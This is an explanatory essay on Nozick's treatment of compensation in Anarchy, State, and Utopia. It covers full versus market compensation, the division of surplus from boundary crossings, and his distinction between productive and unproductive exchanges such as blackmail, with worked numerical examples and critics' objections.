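# Full compensation, market compensation and the division of gains from a boundary crossing

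## What is the difference between restoring a victim and sharing the gains?

Compensation is a payment that makes up for a loss. Usually the parties dispute only the size of the loss, but sometimes the person who caused it gained more by doing so than the victim lost. That person may then owe only enough to leave the victim as well off as if nothing had happened, or may also owe part of the gain. For example, a builder who puts up a warehouse partly on a neighbour's land may gain more from the warehouse than the neighbour loses with the small strip of ground.

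The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) set out the contrast in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book defends a minimal state, which only protects people's lives, liberty, property and contracts. Compensation matters to that defence because Nozick's state begins as a private protection agency that stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights by risky methods and compensates those whom the ban disadvantages. His remarks on dividing gains take up only a few pages, and a reader can follow them without accepting the rest of the book.

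### Boundaries and consent

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around an area in "moral space". The person's body and belongings lie inside the line, and others need permission to enter. A boundary crossing is an act that enters this area without that person's consent, such as driving off in someone's car or breaking someone's arm. Consent removes the wrong, so a punch does not wrong a boxer who has agreed to the match. Nozick thinks people may permit others to do anything to them, unless they have already taken on an obligation to a third party not to allow it.

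Someone who is justified in crossing a boundary may still owe compensation. In *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, Vallentyne (2011) distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Someone infringes a right by crossing the boundary it protects without suitable authorization, and violates it if there is also no conclusive justification. Vallentyne's example is a light blow that is necessary to save millions of lives. The blow infringes a right and may well not violate it, but the striker would typically still owe an apology or some compensation.

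Vallentyne also distinguishes rights that protect a person's choices from rights that protect their interests. Pushing a stranger out of the path of a car without asking infringes a right that protects only choices, but not one that protects only interests. Nozick assumes that rights protect choices, so the holder's consent permits a boundary crossing, but a benefit to the holder does not.

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes two ways a legal system can respond when someone wants to cross a boundary without consent. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it at a price the holder agrees to, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may take the thing if they pay a value set by the state, and a holder who would have demanded more has no remedy. The same house can be protected by a property rule against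 private buyers and by a liability rule against a government that takes land for public use. Nozick, working independently in the same year, treated the issue as a moral one, asking why we should forbid any crossing if the crosser compensates the victim, and why we should permit any crossing to which the victim did not first agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, chapter 4 of Nozick's book treats a right, taken by itself, as a claim protected only by a liability rule, which fits badly with the tone of the rest of the book.

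A liability rule requires a set amount of compensation. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that this may be what the holder would have sold the thing for, which can mean either the least the holder would have accepted or the price the holder would actually have got. These two amounts can differ greatly.

### Full compensation

Nozick's definition, on page 57 of the book, compares two situations. In one of them Y has done an act A, and X has received a payment p. In the other Y has not done A, and X has received nothing. The payment fully compensates X if X is no worse off in the first situation than in the second. If u stands for X's own ranking of situations, the condition is:

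u(A, p) ≥ u(no A, 0)

Economists express the same idea with indifference curves, each of which is the set of situations a person ranks as equally good. Textbooks usually draw a curve through combinations of two goods, which here could be land and money. If someone would be equally happy with a garden or with $40,000 and no garden, both situations are on the same curve. Full compensation puts the victim on a curve at least as high as the one they would have been on without the boundary crossing.

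The ranking is the victim's own, so inconvenience, pain and sentiment count as far as the victim cares about them. The definition sets only a minimum, since any larger payment also meets it. When Nozick treats full compensation as a particular sum, he means the smallest payment that meets the definition, an amount "sufficient, but barely so", and the term has that sense from here on. For some losses no such sum exists. No payment can keep a person who is killed from being worse off, so a rule that allows crossings only if the victim is fully compensated will in effect never allow a killing.

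### The strip of land

Suppose someone owns a strip of land that a builder needs for a project next door. The owner would accept no less than $100,000 for it, and the builder would pay up to $1,000,000. These figures are their reservation prices. In *Just Enough*, Fennell (2013) uses the term for both the lowest sum a seller would take and the highest a buyer would offer.

The difference between the two, $900,000, is the surplus. It exists because the parties value the strip differently, and neither of them need be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation gives a household version, in which a seller would take $50 for an old television and a buyer would pay $100. At a price of $75 each of them comes away $25 better off. At $55 the surplus would still be $50, and the buyer would get $45 of it. The price of the strip works in the same way:

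| Price of the strip | Owner's gain | Builder's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| $400,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| $550,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $0 |

Now suppose that the builder paves the strip without asking. The builder owes $100,000 in full compensation and comes out $900,000 ahead. The compensation doesn't depend on the builder's own valuation, so the owner would get the same $100,000 if the strip were worth $101,000 to the builder, or $50 million. If it were worth only $60,000, a builder who expected to pay full compensation would have no reason to take it, just as there would be no price at which both sides would agree to a sale. As long as both sides know the figures and bargaining does not break down, the strip changes hands in the same cases whether the rule requires consent beforehand or full compensation afterwards, but the two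 rules divide the $900,000 differently.

The $100,000 is what the strip is worth to the owner apart from any hope of selling it to the builder. An owner who had heard about the project might refuse anything under half a million. Nozick admitted that nobody had yet shown how to separate an owner's preferences from the owner's knowledge of what others would pay, but the example assumes that it can be done.

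Nozick also sets aside several problems about the baseline, "shamelessly" by his own account. Suppose a river was already eroding the strip and would have taken half of it within a year. The builder might owe for the land as it stood or for the land as it was going to be. Nozick does tentatively hold that a victim who fails to limit the loss should be compensated only for how much worse off the crossing would have made a reasonably prudent owner. If the owner could have moved some sheep for $2,000 but instead let them wander off, at a cost of $15,000, then on this view the builder owes $2,000 for that part of the loss. Answers to questions like these can raise or lower the $100,000, which also changes the surplus.

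### Market compensation

If the builder had asked first, the two parties might have agreed on any price between $100,000 and $1,000,000. Market compensation is the price they would have reached. Nozick expects it usually to be more than full compensation, and the two amounts are equal only at the bottom of the range. If the parties would have agreed on $400,000, market compensation is $400,000. Of that, $100,000 restores the owner, and the other $300,000 is a third of the $900,000 surplus.

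The reservation prices set the range, but the price within it depends largely on who else is in the market. In one of Fennell's examples, two buyers each value a house at $250,000, and only one owner would sell for less than that, accepting as little as $200,000. The buyers bid the price up to just under $250,000. In another, there is one buyer at $250,000 and two owners, whose lowest prices are $200,000 and $225,000. The buyer can threaten to go to the second owner, and so gets the first owner's house for less than $225,000. Full compensation depends on what the victim loses, which is the same for the $200,000 owner in both examples. Market compensation differs because it also depends on the other buyers and sellers. It is also harder to determine after a crossing, because the negotiation that would have revealed it never took place.

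Despite its name, market compensation differs from fair market value, the measure that the US Constitution requires when a government takes private land. Fair market value is roughly what comparable property sells for. If strips like this one sell for $80,000, an award of fair market value leaves the owner $20,000 short of even full compensation. Fennell lists three things that such an award fails to cover: any value the owner places on the property above its market value, the chance of a surplus from trade, and the autonomy of choosing when to sell. Full compensation covers the first and market compensation covers the first two, but it is much less clear whether either covers the third.

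The first item is disputed. The legal scholar Brian Angelo Lee, to whom Fennell was replying, holds that house prices already include a typical amount of sentimental value, because sellers usually won't part with a home for less. Fennell doubts this because the people who sell are disproportionately those whose attachment is weak or has faded. Fennell compares homes to wedding rings, whose second-hand prices would not be expected to reflect what a ring means to the happily married. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep the owner's $100,000 separate from any figure a valuer could derive from recent sales.

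### What "full" settles and what it leaves open

Full compensation, as Nozick defines it, does not require a share of the gain. It requires only that the owner be as well off as if the builder had never come. A payment of $100,000 achieves that, even though the builder keeps a $900,000 profit. Someone who objects that a payment cannot be "full" without a share of the profit is proposing a different use of the word. The proposal may be sensible, but adopting it would not show that the builder owes the owner more.

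Nozick thought that full compensation, as he defined it, does not cover everything morally owed to the victim, because a rule requiring only full compensation gives one side all the benefit of the exchange. His definition neither supports nor undermines this view, so the argument for it has to rest on something else.

The two questions are easy to confuse, even in careful writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Nozick explains due compensation in one place as whatever keeps the victim from being worse off on balance, and in another as a just division of the benefits that the crosser's act produced. For the strip, the first account gives $100,000 and the second might give $400,000.

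"Worse off" also depends on the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation discusses a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a fair one. Following the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, the entry adds that the choice between these descriptions probably makes little difference to the moral verdict. Similarly, if the owner of the strip receives $100,000, the owner is no worse off than if the builder had stayed away, but $300,000 worse off than if the two had agreed on $400,000. The disagreement is over whether the owner had any claim to that bargain.

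In this example the surplus is nine times the loss. Digital minds, which would run on computer hardware and have experiences or interests that count morally, could make the ratio vastly larger. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some of them could draw far more well-being from a given amount of resources than humans can, and that such minds could make possible wealth many orders of magnitude above current totals. If humans had to give up something to make room for digital minds, the payment that restored the humans might be a minute fraction of the gain, and even one per cent of the surplus could be far larger than that payment.

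## Why did Nozick think that restoration divides the gains unfairly?

Nozick's complaint about full compensation takes up about two pages of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, under the heading "Dividing the Benefits of Exchange". He asks why we shouldn't allow every boundary crossing so long as the crosser fully compensates the victim. One of his answers is that people would live in fear of assault even if they knew any attacker would have to compensate them. He notes that his answer about the gains would remain even if the argument from fear failed.

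### The argument on pages 63 to 65

Nozick does not number his steps, but they amount to this:

1. Full compensation leaves the victim on the same indifference curve as if the crossing had not happened.
2. So a system that allows every crossing on payment of full compensation has the same result as one in which people always agree beforehand, and always at the point on the contract curve that the buyer likes best.
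3. Nobody has produced a reason why every exchange should take place at the point that one party likes best.
4. A rule that always gives one party all the gains, for no reason, divides them unfairly and arbitrarily.
5. So allowing crossings on payment of full compensation alone divides the gains in an "unfair and arbitrary manner".

Nozick does not state the fourth step in the text, but he needs something like it to conclude from the lack of a reason that the division is unfair.

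The contract curve is the set of possible bargains from which neither side can gain unless the other loses. The owner would sell the strip of land for as little as $100,000, and the builder would pay up to $1,000,000. A sale at any price between those figures is on the curve, because changing the price helps one party only by hurting the other. But suppose the builder could also plant a hedge for $5,000 that would be worth $20,000 to the owner. A sale without the hedge is then off the curve, since both would gain if the builder planted it and paid $10,000 less for the land. The parties share an interest in reaching the curve, but their interests conflict over where on it they settle.

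Nozick writes $n for the most the buyer would pay and $m for the least the holder would accept. At a price p, the holder gains p − m and the buyer gains n − p. Full compensation sets p equal to m, so the buyer gets the whole gain of n − m and the holder gets none of it.

The equivalence in the second step is only about who ends up with what. A builder who takes the strip has made no agreement with the owner, but the owner ends up with the same sum as a seller who had to sell at the lowest price they would accept. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, compares this to a rule that everyone with milk to sell must truthfully announce the lowest price they would take. Buyers would then get all the benefit of every sale. We have no such rule for milk, and it is hard to see why a builder who takes land without asking should get better terms than a customer who asks to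 buy milk.

Nozick does not say what the right price would be. He thinks nobody can say without an acceptable theory of just price, and he mentions attempts to construct formulas for dividing gains between two bargainers only as evidence that the problem is unsolved. But he doesn't need such a theory to make his complaint, just as we don't need to know who should have had any particular ball to see that a referee who awards every disputed ball to the home team is doing something wrong.

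### First takers, informed owners and dumping grounds

Nozick then considers how goods would change hands if anyone could take anything as long as they paid full compensation. Suppose that a neighbour, to whom the strip is worth $300,000, takes it before the builder does and pays the owner $100,000. The builder then takes the strip from the neighbour and pays $300,000. The builder gains $700,000, the neighbour gains $200,000, and the owner gains nothing. Nozick asks why this sort of middleman should receive anything, since the neighbour's only contribution was to take the strip first.

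The figure of $100,000 also depends on the owner not knowing what others would pay. An owner who knows that builders would offer $400,000 may come to value the strip at that price, and full compensation would then rise to the level of market compensation. Nozick also asks, in brackets, whether markets would exist at all if people could take a thing and pay only the owner's minimum. They might not, because people would have little reason to offer more, and there would then be no market price for the owner to learn.

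Nozick makes the difficulty worse in a long footnote. Economists usually explain exchange by saying that each side prefers the other's good to its own. Nozick points out that a baseball team may trade a player for one it likes less, because it can then trade the second player to another team for a third whom it likes more than the first. One might reply that the team does prefer the second player, since it knows it can trade him for the third. This reply assumes that people rank a good at least as high as anything they know they can exchange it for. But then nobody who is about to make a trade prefers the other side's good to their own, and the original explanation of exchange fails.

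If the principle is right, an owner who knows that the strip would sell for $400,000 values it at $400,000 or more, so full compensation already includes any share of the surplus that a sale would have brought. Nozick's complaint against full compensation therefore applies most clearly to an owner who had no idea that anyone else wanted the land.

Nozick's complaint covers people who merely damage another's property as well as those who use it, because "dumping grounds for effects are also priceable and marketable resources." In the footnote where he says this, he rejects the distinction between a builder who uses the strip for a warehouse, and so perhaps should pay a market price, and a factory whose soot drifts onto the strip, and which perhaps need only make good the harm. Suppose the soot costs the owner $2,000 a year and a filter would cost the factory $30,000 a year. The factory would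 pay up to $30,000 a year for permission to let the soot fall, so there is a surplus of $28,000 to divide, just as there is with the warehouse.

Nozick's later remarks on pollution do not fit easily with this. In the passages that Sobel quotes from pages 79 and 80, Nozick holds that a polluting activity may be worth allowing if its beneficiaries would pay enough to compensate those it harms, and that the beneficiaries should then actually pay. He mentions covering the victims' costs there, but not giving them a share of what the polluters save. By the footnote's reasoning, the factory's neighbours could ask why they should get only $2,000.

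### Why Nozick does not settle for market compensation

Nozick rejects the obvious remedy of making the crosser pay market compensation, a term he introduces on page 65 for this purpose. He writes that a system of free crossing "cannot avoid the charge of unfairness" by setting compensation at that price. His reason is that negotiation is the best way to discover the price, and that any other method would be very inaccurate and "incredibly cumbersome".

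This is an objection to estimating the price, and Nozick does not object to the price itself. If a court could learn that the builder and the owner would have settled on $400,000, nothing on page 65 explains why ordering the builder to pay that amount would be unfair. But there may be no single price that they would have settled on. Two people with $900,000 to divide might settle on $300,000 one day and $500,000 the next, depending on their patience and mood, and in that case no evidence could reveal what they "would have" agreed.

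The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Nozick attributes to him the stronger view that the just division is the one the parties would settle on, and that requiring them to negotiate is the best way to find it. This is a natural way to develop the passage, but it goes beyond what Nozick says. He says that nobody can tell where the price should be, and he does not add that a price is fair because the parties agreed to it. Owners can be desperate or bad at bargaining, and a negotiated price of $101,000 would give the builder nearly all of the gain.

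On page 68, Nozick imagines someone who announces that they will commit some frightening act whenever they like, and who promises to compensate both the people they injure and the people whom the announcement frightens. He suggests that such a person might have to pay market compensation rather than just full compensation. So he treats market compensation as a suitable standard for some crossings, but he insists that in these cases it is almost impossible to find the amount without real negotiations, because people see their fear differently afterwards. Someone whose broken arm has healed may consider the $2,000 of Nozick's example a good deal, even though they would have demanded ten times as much the week before.

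On page 69 Nozick considers wrongdoers who gain much more than their victims lose, and who might come out ahead even after paying compensation and undergoing a punishment in proportion to the harm. He answers that a retributive theory of punishment also requires removing any ill-gotten gains that remain after the wrongdoer has compensated the victims. So if taking the strip is a punishable wrong, the builder pays the owner $100,000 and also loses the $900,000 profit.

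Nozick does not say that the $900,000 goes to the owner. Earlier, on page 62, he discusses money from fines that is left over after wrongdoers have compensated their victims, and he supposes that a protection agency would use it to lower its prices. He treats the victims as having no further claim because they have received full compensation. This is surprising, since he goes on to argue that full compensation can be unfair to victims. The two passages are consistent if the unfairness is that the crosser keeps the whole gain, but not if it is that the victim receives too little.

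### Crossings without consent

Nozick prefers to solve the problem of dividing gains by requiring people to get consent first. He makes exceptions because this is sometimes impossible. A person may know whom an act will affect but be unable to reach them, or know that it will affect somebody but be unable to find out whom. In other cases, consent can be obtained only at great expense. Nozick's examples include someone who can communicate only after a brain operation and someone spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. He sees no sharp line between the impossible and the very expensive, and asks which term would describe a search that used up the gross national product of the United States.

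Nozick concludes that people may cross a boundary and pay afterwards only if prior consent is impossible or very costly to negotiate. The act must also not be of a kind that spreads fear, and the usual reason for allowing it is that its benefits are great enough for it to "pay its way". For example, a builder who has to prop up a collapsing wall from the owner's side tonight has a good case if the owner is away at sea, but not if the builder could have telephoned first.

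The most efficient policy would be more permissive, allowing any crossing that does not cause fear whenever a prior agreement would cost even slightly more to arrange than compensation afterwards. If lawyers would charge $5,100 to negotiate a sale and $5,000 to settle a claim, the builder could take the strip. Nozick rejects this policy. He writes that efficiency does not justify crossing boundaries for marginal benefits, "even if the compensation is more than full" and the victim therefore shares in the gains.

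That clause is important for interpreting the rest of the chapter. If an unfair division were Nozick's only objection to crossing without consent, a generous payment would answer it. He lists others on page 71. A system that permits crossings for a price uses people as means, and knowing that others may arbitrarily upset their plans burdens them. Some injuries cannot be compensated, and the crosser may not be able to afford compensation for others. Nozick concedes that he has no precise principle for weighing these considerations. He says that fear, the division of gains and the cost of negotiating "delimit our area" but do not yet yield a solution.

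Nozick also doesn't say whether the crosser owes full or market compensation when a crossing is permissible because nobody could negotiate. His argument would have the most practical use in these cases. His objection to full compensation applies to the builder with the collapsing wall as much as to anyone else, but the best way to find the market price is to negotiate, which the builder couldn't do.

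In a footnote, Sobel argues that the cost of negotiating should not matter on a theory of rights. If crossing a boundary without consent and then paying infringes a right, it should be wrong however expensive negotiation would be, unless the alternative is a catastrophe. Otherwise, it should be permissible even when negotiation would be cheap. Sobel suspects that Nozick has slipped from thinking about rights into weighing costs against benefits. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, makes the related charge that Nozick implicitly adopts a restricted conception of natural rights instead of an absolute one.

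One way to answer Sobel is to make the right itself depend on the circumstances, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article reads chapter 4. On this reading, when it is impossible or very difficult to determine and pay the amount due, a right otherwise protected only by a liability rule works as though its holder had a veto. Since people can usually negotiate, and negotiation is the best way to find the amount, they must usually ask first. This explains why transaction costs matter to Nozick, but it also makes the owner's veto depend on how hard it is to calculate a price, which many libertarians would consider a weak basis.

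In *The Shape of Lockean Rights*, Arneson (2005) describes the natural rights tradition as divided over Nozick's question of whether someone may always, sometimes or never infringe a right, provided that the victim gets full compensation. Arneson defines a "hard" libertarian as one who answers "Never!" He favours softer versions of libertarianism and provisionally concludes that a conception of rights quite different from Nozick's looks attractive. Nozick answers "sometimes" in chapter 4, a softer position than his reputation suggests.

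### Does the victim have a claim to a share?

Suppose that the builder pays $100,001. The owner now receives one dollar of the surplus, so the bargain is no longer at the end of the contract curve. Hardly anyone who found $100,000 unfair would be satisfied with this, but Nozick's argument does not explain why. He shows that nobody has justified that one point on the curve, but not that the owner should get a third, a half or any other substantial share.

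Calling $100,000 arbitrary is a weaker objection than it seems, because if there is no acceptable theory of just price, then $550,000 and every other figure in the range are arbitrary too. The $100,000 figure differs because it gives one side all the gains. Nozick's objection therefore depends mostly on the charge of unfairness, which he supports mainly by observing that nobody has given a reason for such a one-sided result.

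The same observation counts against a rule that gives the victim the whole gain. If the builder had to pay the owner $1,000,000, every crossing would in effect take place at the point on the contract curve that the seller likes best. Somebody might defend this rule as a deterrent or a penalty, but in dividing the benefits of exchange it favours one side just as much as full compensation does, so Nozick's argument does not support it.

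A further objection, from Wilkinson's (2003) MA dissertation *The Earnings Thesis*, is that Nozick assumes the two parties must divide all the gains between them. Suppose instead that neither party is entitled to more than the minimum that would have induced them to take part. The owner would receive $100,000 and the builder would give up $1,000,000, with the remaining $900,000 going to neither. Each would then get the worst terms they would have accepted, and the asymmetry that Nozick complains of would be gone. Wilkinson argues that Nozick therefore can't reject this arrangement on the ground that it treats the parties unequally.

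This would be hard to accept as a general rule for sales, since nobody would have any reason to trade. It is less strange for boundary crossings, and Nozick comes close to it on page 69, where the wrongdoer loses the gain and the victim is merely restored. If the owner's complaint is that the builder made a fortune from the land, taking the fortune away from the builder answers it.

Nozick would need a further premise to conclude that the owner should have part of the gains. The premise might be that the gains belong to the owner and the builder together, because each controlled something the gains required. Or it might be that the builder deprived the owner of a sale, and so owes what the sale would have brought. Both are plausible, and the second fits well with Nozick's interest in market compensation. But they support different amounts, and under the second, an owner who would have settled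 for $110,000 can claim no more than that.

### Would a larger payment answer the complaint?

"Cross and compensate" is Sobel's name for the view that people may cross a boundary without consent if they pay full compensation. Sobel thinks Nozick is committed to a limited form of it, and for good reason, because strict property rights in one's own body would forbid far too much. Sobel imagines a pollutant, produced by cars, planes and lawnmowers, whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If nobody may put it on another person's skin without permission, much of the world's economy has to shut down. Under cross and compensate, polluters may carry on if they pay everyone a little for the itching.

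Sobel then argues that Nozick has no good reason to limit the principle. He calls the complaint about dividing gains "reasonable but also easily cured", because the crosser need only pay a somewhat larger sum, set by some fair method of dividing the benefits. Since the crosser may still cross by paying, the complaint does not restore the owner's power to keep others out.

Sobel is right on the last point. If the only thing wrong with a payment of $100,000 is its size, then some other amount would be acceptable, and the builder need not ask permission. "Easily" is more doubtful, because Nozick said that nobody had a fair method of dividing the benefits. Sobel does have an answer to worries about measurement. Nozick often assumes that people know what they owe one another, which would make sense if the debate were about what counts as infringing a right and not about a procedure that a real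 court could follow. In that debate, it would not be an objection that the right price is hard to discover, but it would still be an objection if no right price existed.

Sobel defends cross and compensate against Nozick's limits but does not accept it in the end. One of Sobel's objections starts from Nozick's definition of a property right as the right to determine what happens to a thing. If others may use my body for a price I did not agree to, they seem to be part owners of it, which is Nozick's own complaint against redistributive theories of justice. Sobel also objects that a libertarian who dislikes paternalism should hesitate to let someone cross a person's boundary after that person has expressly refused any payment, just because the crosser predicts that the person will end up no worse off.

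Sobel also describes a man like Howard Hughes, very rich and terrified of contamination, who would accept no sum for slightly dirtier air. Cross and compensate would allow him to stop nearly all industry. Sharing the gains would not help, because there is no surplus to share if the least he would accept is more than the polluters could pay.

One reply to Sobel on Nozick's behalf is that the complaint about division was never meant to stand alone. Nozick objects to cross and compensate because the victim has not consented, and no sum can supply that consent. The evidence is that he refuses to allow crossings for marginal benefits even when the victim receives more than full compensation, and remarks that such a system uses people as means. Sobel says that Nozick never explains this remark. But earlier in the book Nozick holds that people may not be used for other ends "without their consent",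 and on that understanding someone can wrongly use another person without making them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article agrees that compensation may make up for the loss but does not undo the wrong of the use. Varden (2009) similarly argues in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist* that compensation cannot remedy the way Nozick's state infringes the procedural rights of people who never consented to it.

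The reply explains why Nozick would not have accepted Sobel's cure, but it overstates his position if it means that consent always comes first. He refuses to allow crossings without consent for marginal benefits, but he is prepared to allow them with compensation when the benefits are great and nobody can ask for consent beforehand. The compensation that his minimal state owes to the outsiders it restrains rests on a narrower principle. He does not ask for a share of the gains in that case, because he thinks that people who pay only to be rid of a risk have not received the kind of benefit that a productive exchange creates.

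## When does Nozick let one side keep all the gains?

Nozick's minimal state pays the outsiders it restrains under a principle from his discussion of risk, on pages 78 to 87 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. His main example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Nobody can pick out the harmless drivers in advance, so a ban that makes the roads safer also burdens people who would never have caused an accident. Nozick thinks the other road users may impose the ban if they pay for the disadvantage it causes, such as the cost of taxis, but they need not pay the price the driver could have bargained for. This arrangement gives the other road users all the gains from the exchange, although Nozick objects to that kind of division about twenty pages earlier.

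### The driver with epilepsy

Nozick does not think everyone stopped by a ban is owed compensation. He sees no duty to compensate a man I stop, in self-defence, from playing Russian roulette on me, or a manufacturer whose neighbours forbid an efficient but very dangerous process. He first tries to distinguish these cases from the driver's by the kind of act involved. Almost everybody drives, and losing the use of a car is a serious handicap, whereas Russian roulette is not part of most people's lives. But the same act can be described in many ways, and Russian roulette is also a dangerous way of "having fun", which everybody may do.

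Nozick's principle of compensation applies to bans on acts that only might harm others. It requires the people who gain security from such a ban to compensate those whom it disadvantages compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer barred from using its most profitable process is not disadvantaged in this sense if it has other profitable ones, but a manufacturer with no other way to earn a living perhaps is. Nozick has no general theory of disadvantage, and he admits to leaving the principle "in a somewhat fuzzy state".

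The payment can be less than full compensation. Suppose the ban makes the driver spend $4,000 a year on taxis and give up a courier's job that paid $6,000 a year more than the next best job. Full compensation is then $10,000 a year. The other road users would together pay up to $50,000 a year to keep this driver off the road, so if the driver had a right to drive and could sell a promise not to, the price might be anything between $10,000 and $50,000. By analogy with the manufacturer, the principle of compensation seems to require only the $4,000. Nozick accepts that the payment need not make the driver as well off as they would have been without the ban. He also denies that the driver's loss includes the price they could have negotiated.

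Nozick expects the principle to prevent wasteful bans, because people won't pay for a ban that is worth less to them than the disadvantage it causes. But this check would work properly only if they had to pay full compensation. If road users valued the driver's absence at $5,000 and had to pay only $4,000 in compensation, they would pay for a ban that cost the driver $10,000.

Nozick also asks why the road users don't have to negotiate with the drivers. They know who the drivers are, so he can't appeal to the difficulty of finding them, and his earlier argument about dividing gains favours agreement beforehand. He replies that in this type of case it is appropriate "uniformly to select one extremity of the contract curve". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who suppress a risk are not really benefiting, since they only reduce the chance of harm to themselves. Nozick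 needs a special sense of "benefit" here, which his account of productive exchange supplies, because in the ordinary sense these people do benefit, or they would not pay anything.

Warren discusses the legal scholar Randy Barnett's objection that Nozick relies on a "just price" that no market sets. The objection is only partly right. If the road users owed full compensation, the driver's loss would determine the sum, and nobody would need a theory of how to share the other $40,000. But Nozick bases compensation on the driver's disadvantage instead, which requires a standard of normal life that the driver's preferences can't provide. Warren adds that Nozick treats an offer of compensation as sufficient even when the recipient clearly refuses it.

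### Productive and unproductive exchange

Roughly, Nozick calls an exchange productive if it leaves the buyer better off than if the seller had nothing to do with the buyer. Buying bread from a baker is productive in this sense, but paying a man not to break my windows is not, because without him my windows would be safe for free.

He says "roughly" because of a case where your next-door neighbour plans to build an ugly structure and has a right to do so. Nobody else would want to build it, so you would be better off if the neighbour did not exist. Yet Nozick counts paying the neighbour to drop the plan as a productive exchange. If the neighbour instead has no wish to build and draws up the plan only to sell you its cancellation, Nozick calls the exchange unproductive, because it only relieves you of something that would not threaten you if nobody could sell such relief.

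An unproductive exchange therefore meets two conditions:

- **Absence:** the buyer is no better off than if the seller had nothing to do with the buyer.
- **Motive:** the seller threatens to do something only in order to sell a promise not to do it.

Nozick supports the motive condition by imagining that everyone knows such sales are impossible. The neighbour who only wanted money would then have no reason to make the plan, so you would lose nothing, but the neighbour who wanted the structure would build it, and you would lose your chance to prevent it.

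Blackmail meets both conditions. A victim who buys silence would have been as well off if the blackmailer had never appeared, and the blackmailer threatens to talk only to get the money. Nozick allows the seller of such silence to charge only for what it costs the seller, including what others would pay for the secret. If a newspaper has offered $3,000, the blackmailer may charge at most $3,000, even if the victim would pay $100,000.

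A protection racket sells its customers relief from its own violence. Nozick doesn't let a gangster who enjoys violence charge for giving up that pleasure, because morality forbids the violence whether or not anyone offers money to prevent it. But a firm that guards a shop against other people's violence provides a productive service.

On page 86 Nozick uses this distinction to narrow his earlier argument. The question of how to divide the gains arises only when each side receives something productive from the other. A buyer who gets nothing productive may fairly pay the seller bare compensation, "if any compensation is due the other party at all".

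The restriction fits Nozick's earlier complaint that nobody had given a reason for always favouring one side, because there is a reason in the blackmail case. The $100,000 that the victim would pay reflects only the damage the blackmailer could do, and the victim would have kept the whole sum if the blackmailer had stayed away. Transferring the strip of land produces a gain because it is worth $900,000 more to the builder than to its owner, but keeping the secret gives the victim nothing new.

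The driver with epilepsy is a harder case, because only the absence condition holds. The driver wants to get to work, not to be paid to stop driving. Nozick answers that the other road users gain "only a lessened probability" of a boundary crossing that nobody may commit intentionally. This is plausible, since people should not have to share their gains with someone to avoid being run over. But the answer depends on their right not to be hit as well as on the exchange being unproductive. The neighbour's structure also makes you worse off than if the neighbour did not exist, yet Nozick doesn't limit the neighbour to bare compensation, presumably because the structure threatens none of your rights.

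### The neighbour and the author

One of Nozick's examples does not fit the two conditions. A writer researching a book discovers a fact about someone that would help sales. Suppose that including it would raise the writer's royalties by $8,000, and that the person would pay $100,000 to keep it out. Nozick allows the writer to charge at most $8,000, the expected difference in royalties, for leaving it out.

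Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, an MIT doctoral dissertation on Nozick's book, objects that the writer is in the same position as the neighbour who really wants the structure. In both cases the buyer would be better off if the seller had never existed, and the seller has a reason to go ahead other than selling a promise to stop. Yet Nozick lets the neighbour charge any price the two agree on, while the writer may charge only the lost royalties. Rabinowitz finds nothing in Nozick's text to justify the difference, unless speech is special, which Nozick never argues.

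Rabinowitz proposes a third category. In a semi-productive exchange, the buyer pays someone not to do a thing and is no better off than if that person had never existed, but the seller's motive is not to sell the promise. The neighbour, the writer and the driver all belong in it, and Nozick treats each of them differently:

| Seller | Does the absence condition hold? | Does the motive condition hold? | What Nozick allows the seller |
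|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour who wants the structure | Yes | No | A negotiated price |
| Writer | Yes | No | Lost royalties |
| Driver with epilepsy | Yes | No | Compensation for disadvantage |
| Blackmailer | Yes | Yes | Only what silence costs |
| Protection racket | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Rabinowitz also tests the rule for writers on a worse case, in which a writer learns that the president of a famous corporation rose to the top through blackmail and fraud. If the president may stop publication by covering the lost royalties, the writer has to take the money and keep quiet, which Rabinowitz calls outrageous. The rule could instead let the writer refuse any payment and publish, but forbid the writer to accept more than the royalties. That would be no better, because Nozick would have to forbid a deal that both sides want and that crosses nobody's boundary, such as someone paying the writer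 $20,000 to keep quiet.

In a footnote, Nozick adds that a writer who delights in revealing secrets "may charge differently". Rabinowitz takes this to mean that such a writer may also charge for the lost pleasure. A writer who would get $5,000 worth of enjoyment from another person's embarrassment could then ask for $13,000 instead of $8,000. As Rabinowitz points out, this is very hard to reconcile with Nozick's principle that nobody may use another person merely as a means.

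### Forbidding what violates no right

Nozick thinks that others may forbid blackmail altogether, as well as limit its price. This is surprising because he holds earlier in the book that the question of forbidding an act arises only if the act crosses the boundary of someone's rights, and a blackmailer who reveals a true secret crosses no boundary. On Rabinowitz's reconstruction, Nozick retreats from the earlier claim and relies on a new principle: I may forbid an act that does not threaten my rights if paying you not to do it would be an unproductive exchange and I give you proper compensation. Whoever forbids the blackmail then crosses the blackmailer's boundary, and the blackmailer has a claim to compensation, though the amount may be nothing.

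The philosopher Eric Mack made a similar criticism in *Nozick on Unproductivity* (1981). He found "two quite separate strands of justifications for prohibition" in Nozick, as quoted in Wysocki's *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness* (2024). One is that the act violates rights, and the other is that refraining from it is an unproductive service. Mack found it startling that a theory of rights should contain the second justification and that few readers had noticed it.

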